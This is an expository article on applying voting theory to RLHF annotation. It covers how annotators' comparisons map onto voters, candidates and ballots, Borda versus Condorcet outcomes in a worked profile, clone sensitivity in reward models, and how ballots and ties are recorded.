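# Treating annotator preferences as votes: candidates, rankings and preference distributions

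## The terms of voting theory and what annotators produce

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. In the standard case, an election, voters rank candidates and a rule determines the winner from the rankings. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued over such rules in eighteenth-century France, and Kenneth Arrow began the modern theory in the 1950s. Over the past few years, researchers have applied the theory to the annotators whom AI developers hire to compare, rank or rate the output of language models. Developers train models on these annotators' answers, so the answers affect everyone who later uses the models.

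An annotator who prefers one response to another is much like a voter who prefers one candidate to another. Many of voting theory's results about disagreement can therefore be applied to annotation, but only where the annotation data have the form those results assume, and often they do not.

### How annotators' answers train a model

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. It picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can yield many responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for making the better responses more frequent. People first judge sample responses. A second program, the reward model, then learns to predict their judgments. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model.

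Annotators judge responses in several ways. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a Cohere model, describes a common method, which Cohere used to compare finished models. The annotator sees one prompt and two responses in random order, scores each response from 1 to 5, and then picks one of five verdicts, ranging from "much better" for one response, through a tie, to "much better" for the other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36. OpenAI instructed the contractors to infer what the prompt's writer had wanted, so their rankings don't simply record their personal tastes.

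The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a numerical score, r(x, y). Training it requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices, usually the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other) over all recorded comparisons. Each term is large when the other response has the higher score. The last stage of RLHF shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

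### Why conflicting answers make this a collective decision

Every response gets one score, the same for everybody, which is harmless if annotators agree. They agree on most comparisons but disagree on many. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and agreement was similar four years later on a quite different task. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

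One can read such figures as noise, on the view that a best response exists, annotators see it imperfectly, and averaging over many of them cancels the mistakes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that RLHF methods build in this view by assuming that human preferences reflect a true reward function, up to random error. Some disagreement surely is error. But agreement among the experts in the 2026 study varied with the subject, from 0.503 for law and regulation down to 0.348 for the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One would expect this pattern if part of the conflict were a matter of taste, though it could also arise if reports on the arts were harder to judge.

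Better evidence comes from a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Each participant saw 20 prompts with four responses each. Three of the four were model-generated responses that the researchers had hand-picked to express different values, such as traditional and secular ones. The researchers averaged each person's choices over the prompts, and in every country a substantial share of people fell in each corner of the resulting map of values. A single mistake affects an average over many choices less than it affects one label, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole spread.

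Preferences can conflict when a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on the user's faith, while others want a secular one. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer the secular reply. With only these two responses to compare, Bradley–Terry training gives the secular reply a lead of log(60/40), or about 0.41 points. The lead would be the same if all 100 annotators were torn and each had a 60% chance of picking the secular reply on a given day, so we can't tell from the scores whether annotators disagree with each other or are each undecided.

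In the textbook version of the last stage, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β sets how hard the developer pushes the model toward responses with higher reward r. A model that began by giving the two replies equally often would, at β = 10, give the secular one about 98% of the time. The 40 annotators who wanted the other reply have, in effect, lost a vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that where annotators really do disagree, training a reward model is a form of preference aggregation as well as a statistical estimate, and it settles trade-offs between people without showing how. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often give only partial or implicit reasons, or none at all, for such choices, including whether to preserve disagreement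 or average it out.

Voting terms entered this discussion mainly in 2024. Conitzer and colleagues wrote their position paper after a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They asked who gets a say in RLHF, in what format, and how the answers are combined, as one would ask about an election. At about the same time, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compared social choice and RLHF and listed their differences. By June 2026 there was enough work for Halpern and colleagues to survey, much of it on which voting rule a given training method resembles.

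### The terms

A **voter** is a member of the group whose preferences count, and a **candidate**, or alternative, is one of the options. In annotation, the voters are the annotators and the candidates are usually responses to one fixed prompt. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the same mapping in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*.

Voting theory normally assumes that each voter has a **linear order** over the candidates, a ranking from best to worst. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, defines a linear order by three conditions on the relation "x is at least as good as y", and annotation data can violate any of them.

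- *Completeness.* For any two candidates, the voter holds at least one of them to be at least as good as the other. An annotator who compares a with b and a with c, and picks a both times, has left b against c open. The record of that annotator's answers is incomplete, even if the annotator has a view on the missing pair.
- *Transitivity.* If x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. An annotator might prefer a to b because it is more accurate, b to c because it is shorter, and c to a because it is friendlier. Each answer is reasonable taken singly, but no ranking contains all of them.
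- *Antisymmetry.* Two different candidates are never each at least as good as the other. In plain words, there are no ties. An annotator who selects the tie option in Cohere's interface breaks this condition.

Three responses make three pairs, so an annotator who must choose a side on each pair can answer in eight ways. Six of these correspond to the six possible rankings. The conditions for a ranking exclude only the other two, which are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

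A **ballot** is what a voter submits. It may be a complete ranking, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* also allows ballots that name one candidate, name several, or assign grades. A single click on the better of two responses is therefore a ballot, though it carries very little information. According to the same entry, a ballot may express either a voter's personal preference or a judgment about which candidate is better by some standard. An annotator who follows instructions about helpfulness is doing the second at least in part, but the formal definitions are the same in both cases.

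A **profile** is the list of all voters' rankings, one per voter. Xiao and colleagues relax the definition for RLHF and let an entry be any set of pairwise answers, even one with gaps or cycles. The relaxed version still needs a record of who gave which answer, preferably with several people judging the same responses, and such records are surprisingly hard to find. *Whose Gold?*, a 2026 paper on disagreement between groups of annotators, reports that two well-known datasets were unusable for its comparison because PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item, and HelpSteer2 contains aggregated scores with no annotator identities.

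An **aggregation rule** is a function that takes a profile and returns a collective result. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on machine learning from human preferences, distinguishes social choice functions, which return a winner, from social welfare functions, which return a full ranking. For language models, it is useful to allow two more kinds of result: a set of scores and a **lottery**, which is a probability distribution over the candidates. The definition doesn't require fairness, so it covers a rule that always copies the same annotator's ranking as well as plurality rule, which elects the candidate with the most first places. Xiao and colleagues observe that reward-model training is also an aggregation rule, since it takes comparisons and returns scores that rank the responses.

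| Voting theory | Annotation | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Annotator | The model's users are mostly other people |
| Candidate | One response to a fixed prompt | The supply of possible responses has no limit |
| Linear order | An annotator's full ranking of the responses | Developers seldom collect it in full |
| Ballot | One comparison, one pick from several, a set of ratings, or a ranking | Ties and gaps are common |
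| Profile | All annotators' rankings for the prompt | Many datasets drop annotator identities |
| Aggregation rule | Reward-model training, or any other way of combining the answers | It usually has to cover responses that nobody judged |
| Outcome | A best response, a ranking, scores, or a lottery | The users see the trained model's responses, not this outcome |

Dai and Fleisig give the most weight to the gap concerning unjudged responses. An election has to judge only the people who stood, while a reward model has to score text that did not exist when the annotators did their work. Dai and Fleisig therefore treat a prompt together with its response as the candidate, so that one rule covers every prompt. Halpern and colleagues fix a single prompt and a short list of responses for much of their analysis, which sets this problem aside and makes the definitions easy to check by hand.

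### Profile 1

Suppose 100 annotators each rank three responses, a, b and c, to the same prompt. All six possible rankings occur except b a c and c a b.

| Annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 45 | a b c |
| 10 | a c b |
| 35 | b c a |
| 10 | c b a |

This is Profile 1. Candidate a has 55 first places, b has 35 and c has 10, so a wins under plurality rule, and more than half of the annotators rank it first.

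First-place counts use only the top of each ranking. The **pairwise share** of one candidate over another is the fraction of voters who rank the first above the second. Halpern and colleagues write it P(y ≻ y′) and read it as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′. The annotators who rank a b c (45) or a c b (10) prefer a to b, so the share of a over b is 55%. The same two groups prefer a to c, so that share is also 55%. Those who rank a b c (45) or b c a (35) prefer b to c, so that share is 80%. Since nobody reports a tie, subtracting each share from 100% gives the reverse shares: 45% for b over a, 45% for c over a and 20% for c over b.

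A **Condorcet winner** is a candidate that a majority prefers to each other candidate in one-on-one comparisons. In Profile 1 this is candidate a, which beats both b and c by 55 to 45. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If a third of the annotators ranked the candidates a b c, a third b c a and a third c a b, then two thirds would prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. This is a **Condorcet cycle**, and it arises even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

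The **Borda score** of a candidate is the sum of its pairwise shares against all the others. It can also be calculated from positions in the rankings. With three candidates, each first place earns 2 points, each second place 1 and each last place 0, and the score is the total divided by the number of voters.

| Response | First places | Second places | Last places | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
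| a | 55 | 0 | 45 | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
| b | 35 | 55 | 10 | 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.25 |
| c | 10 | 45 | 45 | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 |

By this measure b comes first, even though a majority of the annotators prefer a to every other response. As the columns of places show, every annotator puts a either first or last, while only 10 put b last. Response b gains more from its large win over c than it loses from its narrow defeat by a. Under idealised conditions, reward-model training ranks responses by a version of this score.

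Profile 1 is not unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which C beats every rival head to head, including B by 11 votes to 10, but B wins on Borda points by 44 to 38. The Condorcet argument for C is that it wins every contest, while the Borda argument for B is that margins also carry information and B's only defeat is by one vote. The dispute is still open. Mathias Risse and Steven Brams are among those who would elect the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett are among those who side with Borda.

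## Choosing the candidates and the voters

Profile 1 took its three responses and 100 annotators as given. Annotation data don't come with the official lists of candidates and voters that an election has, so anyone who applies a voting rule to them has to decide what counts as a candidate and who counts as a voter. Either decision can change the winner, even if every annotator's preferences stay the same.

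### Responses, prompt-response pairs and whole systems

The narrowest choice of candidates is a handful of responses to one prompt, as in Profile 1. Every annotator can read all the responses, and a ranking of them means roughly what a ranking means in an election. But the result covers only that prompt, so a developer with 50,000 prompts would have to hold 50,000 elections, and the results wouldn't apply to new prompts.

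Dai and Fleisig therefore put the prompt-response pairs for all prompts into a single set of candidates, which one reward function has to score. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so their ballots over this set are incomplete. Someone who compares two poems about rain and then two recipes for soup hasn't said whether the better poem beats the better recipe. Dai and Fleisig assume that this comparison has a sensible answer, but the annotators' choices don't determine it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to the poem prompt doesn't change any predicted choice between responses to the same prompt. If the trained model scores poems above recipes, that is a result of how it generalises rather than how annotators voted.

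Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, list a third option, in which the candidate is the language model that generated the answer. The list of candidates is then short and fixed again, which suits a developer deciding which of several finished models to release. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides data that could be used for such an election, covering 1,500 people talking to 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, up to four models answered it, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". One could treat these ratings as a ballot on the models, but participants chose their own prompts, so a model's support depends partly on which participants it answered and what they asked.

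Conitzer and colleagues also consider treating all possible parameter settings of a network as the candidates, but dismiss this as conceptually intractable. Another option is to use probability distributions over responses. This makes some sense because language models already sample their responses at random, and any single answer to a controversial question leaves something out. Annotators would struggle to compare two distributions directly, but they could rank individual responses instead, since many voting rules turn such rankings into a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over the responses.

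The list of candidates is fixed and finite, as in an election, only when the candidates are whole systems. When they are responses or prompt-response pairs, the list is a sample from an unlimited space. Each annotator sees a small part of the sample, and only a few annotators see each response. Halpern and colleagues point out that the learned preferences then have to extend to new responses, new prompts and new people. Some familiar requirements on voting rules also lose their meaning, such as the common requirement that a candidate ranked first by most voters should win. Dai and Fleisig see no clear way to apply it when the aim is to score text rather than pick a winner. A response ranked first would also be first only among the responses sampled.

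### Describing candidates by their features

If candidates are known only by name, votes on one give no information about another. The usual solution is to describe candidates by their properties, so that support for old responses can be used to estimate support for new ones that resemble them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call their version of this **linear social choice**. Each candidate c has a feature vector x_c, a list of d numbers that describe it. Each voter i has a vector of d weights, θ_i, for how much that voter likes or dislikes each feature. The voter's score for the candidate is the inner product ⟨θ_i, x_c⟩, which is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The collective result must also be a single vector of weights, shared by all voters. In practice, the features can come from a language model with its final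 layer removed, which turns any text into a list of numbers.

Two features are enough to reproduce Profile 1. Suppose the first measures humour and the second measures detail, with a = (2, 0), b = (0, 2) and c = (0, 1).

| Annotators | Weights (humour, detail) | Scores of a, b, c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | (1, 0.5) | 2, 1, 0.5 | a b c |
| 10 | (1, −0.5) | 2, −1, −0.5 | a c b |
| 35 | (0, 1) | 0, 2, 1 | b c a |
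| 10 | (−1, −0.5) | −2, −1, −0.5 | c b a |

We can also predict the votes on a response that nobody has read, such as d = (1, 1.5). The four groups would score it 1.75, 0.25, 1.5 and −1.75, so the first three would rank it second and the last would rank it third. Overall, d would beat b by 55 to 45, beat c by 90 to 10 and lose to a by 45 to 55. A rule that works only on a fixed list could not be used to make these predictions.

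However, the rankings don't reveal the weights, and rankings of only three responses constrain them very loosely. An annotator with weights (1, 0.9) also ranks the original responses in the order a b c, with scores of 2, 1.8 and 0.9, but gives d a score of 2.35 and puts it first. If all 45 annotators in the largest group had these weights, d would beat a by 90 to 10. Comparisons among more responses, with more varied features, would narrow down the weights.

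Features also limit which rankings a voter can hold. With two features, a voter's weights are a point in a plane. For any two responses, a line through the origin separates the weights that favour one from those that favour the other. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so at most 45 lines divide the plane into at most 90 sectors. Each sector corresponds to one ranking, so voters can hold at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. Ge and colleagues call a ranking *feasible* if some set of weights can produce it, and they assume that every voter's ranking is feasible.

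*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the smallest example. If three candidates have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear score can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, which allows two of the six possible rankings. Profile 1 contains four rankings, so one feature cannot represent it. Nasipuri and colleagues loosen the model by adding a separate correction to each candidate's score. This makes every ranking possible, but nobody can compute the correction for a response that wasn't on the list. Only the linear part applies to new text, and scoring new text was the reason for using features.

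The effect of this restriction depends on the features and the number of candidates. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, observe that the scores are linear in the chosen features, not necessarily in the raw qualities of a response. If people like detail only up to a point, the square of detail can be added as a feature. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, most rankings become impossible once the number of candidates exceeds the number of features by more than one. A language model represents a text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so this limit should rarely matter for a list of nine responses to one prompt. It does matter when the candidates are all the prompt-response pairs in a large dataset, where a fitted linear reward can even contradict a unanimous preference.

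Dai and Fleisig also treat each annotator's weights as a draw from a population of possible weights, so the voters, like the candidates, are a sample from a larger set.

### Near-copies on the list

Features help with responses that nobody has judged, but we still have to choose which responses to include as candidates, and that choice can determine the result.

Suppose the language model produces k extra versions of a that differ only in wording. Annotators treat each version as they treat a when they compare it with b or c, and they split 50–50 between any two versions. Each extra version then adds 0.50 to a's Borda score and 0.45 to b's.

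| Extra copies of a | Borda score of a (1.10 + 0.50k) | Borda score of b (1.25 + 0.45k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 3.10 | 3.05 |

At the fourth copy, *a* overtakes *b*, although no annotator's preferences have changed. Response *b* owes its lead to its 80–20 win over *c*, and every extra copy of *a* makes *c* a smaller part of the list. If a candidate's contest with itself counts as a tie, *a* comes out ahead of *b* exactly when *c* makes up less than one sixth of the list. With four extra copies there are seven responses, so *c* is one seventh. Four extra copies of *b* would also put *a* in front, because each adds 0.55 to *a*'s total and only 0.50 to *b*'s.

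Reward models also have this sensitivity. Halpern and colleagues explain that idealised Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against the distribution of responses used in the comparisons. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers, and the number of paraphrases depends on sampling and filtering as much as on anyone's preferences.

Other rules react to copies differently. Under plurality rule, one extra copy of candidate a splits its 55 first places into 27 and 28, and candidate b wins with 35. Conitzer and colleagues give a similar example, in which a group choosing where to have dinner prefers a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one by 52% to 48%. If someone counts the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters divide evenly between the floors and the Indian restaurant wins.

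Voting theorists define such copies by the ballots. Two candidates are **clones** if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule satisfies *independence of clones*, a condition that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, if removing one of the pair changes neither which of the other candidates win nor whether a member of the pair wins. In Profile 1, b and c are clones because every annotator ranks a either first or last. If c is removed, a beats b by 55 to 45, so the Borda winner changes from b to a. Yet 80 of the 100 annotators prefer b to c, which would be unusual for duplicates. The ballots show only that nobody places a between b and c, and the two texts may have little in common.

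The definition also misses many real duplicates, because two paraphrases stop being clones if even one annotator ranks something between them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, therefore uses two measures of how close a pair comes to being clones. α is the smallest share of voters that must be removed to make the pair perfect clones, and β is the average number of candidates that voters rank between the two. For a and b in Profile 1, both equal 0.45, because 45 annotators rank c between them.

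A few rules are independent of perfect clones, including instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, none of the clone-proof rules he studied keeps this guarantee when α or β is even slightly above zero. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and deliberation experiments, he finds that the closer two candidates are to being clones, the less often removing one changes the outcome.

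Procaccia and colleagues define near-copies by features instead of ballots. They call a training method *robust to approximate clones* if, for any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one meets two conditions:

- the new response and its neighbour receive scores within δ of each other;
- no response that was already on the list has its score change by more than δ.

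They require this only when the recorded pairwise shares match those of the population, because with less complete data an extra response may add information. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry training, with the usual penalty on large scores, does not meet this requirement.

Their remedy gives less weight to responses that are close to others. Each response's weight is the share of the response space that lies nearer to it than to any other response on the list. In their illustration, the space is a unit square with responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and cuts the original's weight to 0.025, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Training multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses,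 and the final scores rank responses by a weighted version of the Borda score. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones, provided that small changes in a response's features never cause large changes in annotators' own scores.

In Profile 1, suppose that a and all its copies share a weight of one third, and that b and c have a third each. Then b leads a by 0.583 to 0.533 however many copies the model produces. But a still wins whenever c's weight is below one sixth, and c's weight depends on the embedding that turns text into numbers, the distance measure, and the size of the region that counts as the space of possible responses. Two developers with identical ballots but different embeddings could therefore get different winners. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that the guarantee holds relative to a fixed geometry, so the designer no longer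 has to find duplicates but does have to specify when two responses count as close.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, which differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance had the highest average score on the original data, but art did after near-copies were added. With the weights, the averages hardly changed. The researchers say that this experiment, with one prompt and simulated annotators, doesn't show how common the problem is. Their theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, whereas a newly generated response often appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as a candidate.

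### Annotators, users and the public

In most elections, the voters are mostly the people who live with the result. In annotation, the annotators supply the judgments, but users talk to the finished model and the wider public lives with whatever those users do with it. Conitzer and colleagues start from the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, and treat annotators as a sample that should represent them. They suggest borrowing the methods that select citizens' assemblies, or letting stakeholders elect representatives. In the earlier research they reviewed, however, developers had recruited through Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI or Lionbridge, and so had reached people available for paid online work.

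The make-up of the annotator pool can matter as much as the list of candidates. In Profile 1, 35 annotators rank the responses in the order b, c, a. If the developer had recruited only 27 of them and everyone else had stayed the same, a would have had the highest Borda score. Recruiters change the pool by that much without noticing, by opening a task at a certain hour or in a certain language.

PRISM is a good starting point because Kirk and colleagues documented their recruitment closely. They found participants on Prolific, a platform for paid research volunteers, in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they used samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to keep regions with many Prolific workers from dominating. The participants were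 born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English and leaned White, Western and educated. Even the two census-matched samples were somewhat skewed. Although the recruitment was meant to broaden the range of voices, about 84% of participants had already used a language model, directly or inside another product.

The PRISM survey also suggests when the choice of annotators may matter most. Participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. The importance of a model aligning with values received an average rating of 54, and the answers ranged widely. Changing the annotators would probably affect judgments of fluency less than judgments of a reply about religion or abortion.

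Later collections drew on very different groups of voters. The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues had ten times as many participants as PRISM, but in only five countries. The 2026 study of research reports used three experts for each pair. A large public sample is better for learning how populations differ over values, and a few experts may be better at telling whether a report is sound. Neither group can replace the other, even though both produce the same kind of record, a list of which response beat which.

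### Judging by someone else's standard

Kirk and colleagues gave their participants no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted people's own views. Companies, however, often give guidelines. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that Anthropic asked annotators to judge responses by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic later developed this approach into Constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides the comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors were asked instead to work out what the prompt's writer wanted, so they voted partly on that person's behalf.

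Guidelines change what a vote means. When 100 annotators apply one company's rules, their labels express the company's preference. The labels are more like 100 readings of one ballot than 100 separate ballots, so averaging them makes sense. Suppose the guidelines imply a correct answer and each annotator independently finds it with a probability of 60%. A majority of 101 annotators will be right about 98% of the time. If the annotators are instead reporting their own views and split 60 to 40, the majority is neither right nor wrong, and 40% of the annotators are outvoted. The recorded counts could be identical in the two cases, so anyone treating a dataset as an election needs to see the instructions as well as the labels. They shouldn't describe a result as the annotators' choice if the instructions settled it in advance.

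Real guidelines probably fall somewhere between these cases. Annotators have to interpret words like "harmless", and their own values are likely to influence how they do so. Researchers could measure the guidelines' effect by having the same people judge the same responses with and without them.

Hollender and Kraiczy take the idea further by replacing the annotators with *principles* as the voters. Each principle ranks responses by how well they satisfy it. This makes unanimity more useful. Hundreds of people will rarely all agree on a comparison, but helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness often will, and it would be hard to defend a reward model that prefers a response that is worse on all three. Equal treatment of voters loses much of its appeal, because a developer may have good reasons to count harmlessness twice, which would be harder to justify for one person's vote. Conitzer and colleagues,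 who also discuss principles as voters, add that the principles could come from an earlier vote among people.

### Tasks as voters

When the candidates are whole AI systems, the tests they take can serve as the voters. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach. Each test ranks the systems by its own measure, and a voting rule combines the rankings. This is appealing because nobody has to convert seconds, points and percentages to a common scale.

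Their running example is a pentathlon with three competitors, A, B and C, and five unrelated events. C finishes ahead of A in most events and ahead of B in most events, so C is the Condorcet winner. A and C tie under both plurality rule and Borda. The event rankings ABC, ACB, CAB, CAB and BCA, for example, produce this result. The Elo system, which comes from chess and is now commonly used to compare language models, also rates A and C equally. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one.

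Developers often test several versions of one system, and these near-copies can distort the ratings here too. In another example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time, because the many close contests with B's copies outweigh the one lopsided result.

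Tasks have no interests, so ignoring a task is not unfair to it. Giving each task one vote therefore needs another justification, such as the task's relevance to the system's intended use, and Lanctot and colleagues leave the weights to the evaluator. Two citizens with the same opinions should each have a vote, but two nearly identical arithmetic tests give arithmetic double influence for no obvious reason. Lanctot and colleagues still decline to require that results stay the same when a task is copied, because an evaluator would then have no way to give important tasks more weight.

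*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) treats redundancy among benchmarks as a bias to correct. Its method places the items to be weighted in a space where similar items lie close together. Every point within a fixed radius of an item acts as a small voter, which divides its vote equally among all the items within that radius. Items in a crowded region therefore get less weight than an isolated item, which doesn't have to share its votes. As with the weights for responses, somebody has to choose the distance measure, but this method also requires a choice of radius.

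## Recording each annotator's preferences as a ranking

After choosing the candidates and voters, a developer records the ballots. Annotators rarely submit the full rankings used in voting theory. They choose the better of two responses, pick a favourite out of four, or give each response a number, and the analyst has to work out how much of a ranking these answers contain.

### How much of a ranking each ballot fixes

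A linear order of K responses shows which response the annotator prefers in each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs. Other ballots show this for only some pairs, so several rankings remain consistent with the annotator's answers. Four responses, for example, form 6 pairs and have 24 possible rankings.

| Ballot on four responses | Pairs settled | Rankings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 | 12 |
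| Best of four | 3 | 6 |
| Ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Full ranking | 6 | 1 |

Halpern and colleagues describe a single comparison as the usual ballot in RLHF. It rules out half of the possible rankings but doesn't show how the annotator would order the other five pairs. The developer has to infer those preferences either from other people's answers, which assumes that annotators are interchangeable, or from a model of this annotator's tastes, such as the feature weights in linear social choice.

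An annotator who picks the best of four responses shows that they prefer it to each of the other three, but not how they would rank those three. The developer again needs other people's answers or a model to fill in the rest of the ranking.

If an annotator gives two responses different ratings, the ratings show which one they prefer, provided that they used the scale in the same way throughout and would make the same choice with the two responses side by side. Neither condition is certain to hold, since an annotator may become stricter after reading a very good response. Coarse scales also force ties. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, collected ratings from 1 to 5 on 15 responses to each of 50 prompts, with 25 ratings per response. Anyone who rated all 15 responses to a prompt would have to tie at least 15 of the 105 pairs.

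A full ranking has no missing places to fill in, but it may record preferences the annotator doesn't have. Unless the interface allows ties, an annotator with no preference between the last two of six responses still has to rank one above the other.

### From one ranking to many comparisons

Reward-model training usually takes comparisons as input, so developers convert rankings into pairs. The ranking a b c d becomes a over b, a over c, a over d, b over c, b over d and c over d. In a ranking of K responses, the top response wins K−1 comparisons, the second wins K−2, and so on down to zero, for a total of K(K−1)/2. Each InstructGPT ranking of nine responses therefore gives 36 comparisons. Ranking also reduces reading, since 36 separate comparisons would show an annotator 72 texts instead of nine.

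But the 36 comparisons are not independent, because the eight between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. Nine responses can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, while 36 independent choices would have about 69 billion possible outcomes. If an annotator misreads one response, all eight comparisons that include it may also be wrong.

Profile 1 shows what happens if we ignore this. The 100 rankings give 200 comparisons between a and another response, and a wins 55% of them. Every annotator ranks a either first or last, so each annotator's two comparisons always have the same result. That leaves only 100 independent observations, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If we treated all 200 comparisons as independent, we would get about 3.5 points instead.

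*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a related problem in training OpenAI's reward model. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model overfitted after a single pass, because each response in a ranking of K could appear in K−1 separate updates. The team instead processed all the comparisons from one ranking together and divided their total loss by the number of pairs. Each comparison from a ranking of nine then has a sixth of the weight of one from a ranking of four, so the two rankings count equally, which is closer to giving each ballot one vote.

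The contractors also rated every response from 1 to 7 before ranking it, and the interface encouraged them to mark ties between responses of similar quality. The reward model was not trained on the ratings or the ties.

### What datasets collect now

In several datasets from 2025 and 2026, annotators compare two responses at a time but can also record how strongly they prefer one. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how a language model should use what it remembers about a user, participants judged one answer "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or the two "about the same". The researchers kept 821 judgments from 87 people. *Artificial Hivemind* includes both ratings and comparisons marked as strong or weak, for a total of 31,250 annotations.

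*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response over another, uses the MultiPref dataset of 10,461 response pairs. Two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two crowdworkers judged each pair. After the researchers removed the longest texts, 26.32% of the annotations were ties, which they ignored in both training and testing.

*MER 2026* (2026) discards more. For its test set, three annotators per video chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it, or declared a tie. The organisers kept only the 380 of 1,000 samples on which the annotators reached a consensus. That makes sense for a test that needs a correct answer, but it removes most of the disagreement that a voting rule is meant to handle.

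Releases of individual answers have become somewhat more common. An update to HelpSteer2 added the individual annotations behind its aggregated scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on annotator disagreement. Building a profile from them would also require knowing which scores came from the same person.

### Ties and missing answers

A linear order cannot represent ties or missing comparisons. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) defines several looser kinds of order that can.

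- A **partial order** is transitive and never puts x above y and y above x at once, but it may leave any number of pairs unordered.
- A **weak order** is a partial order with one more condition: if x is above z, then every other candidate y is below x or above z. The candidates then fall into tied groups, with the groups themselves in order.
- A **semiorder** is a partial order in which each candidate has a number, and x is above y only if x's number is larger by more than 1.

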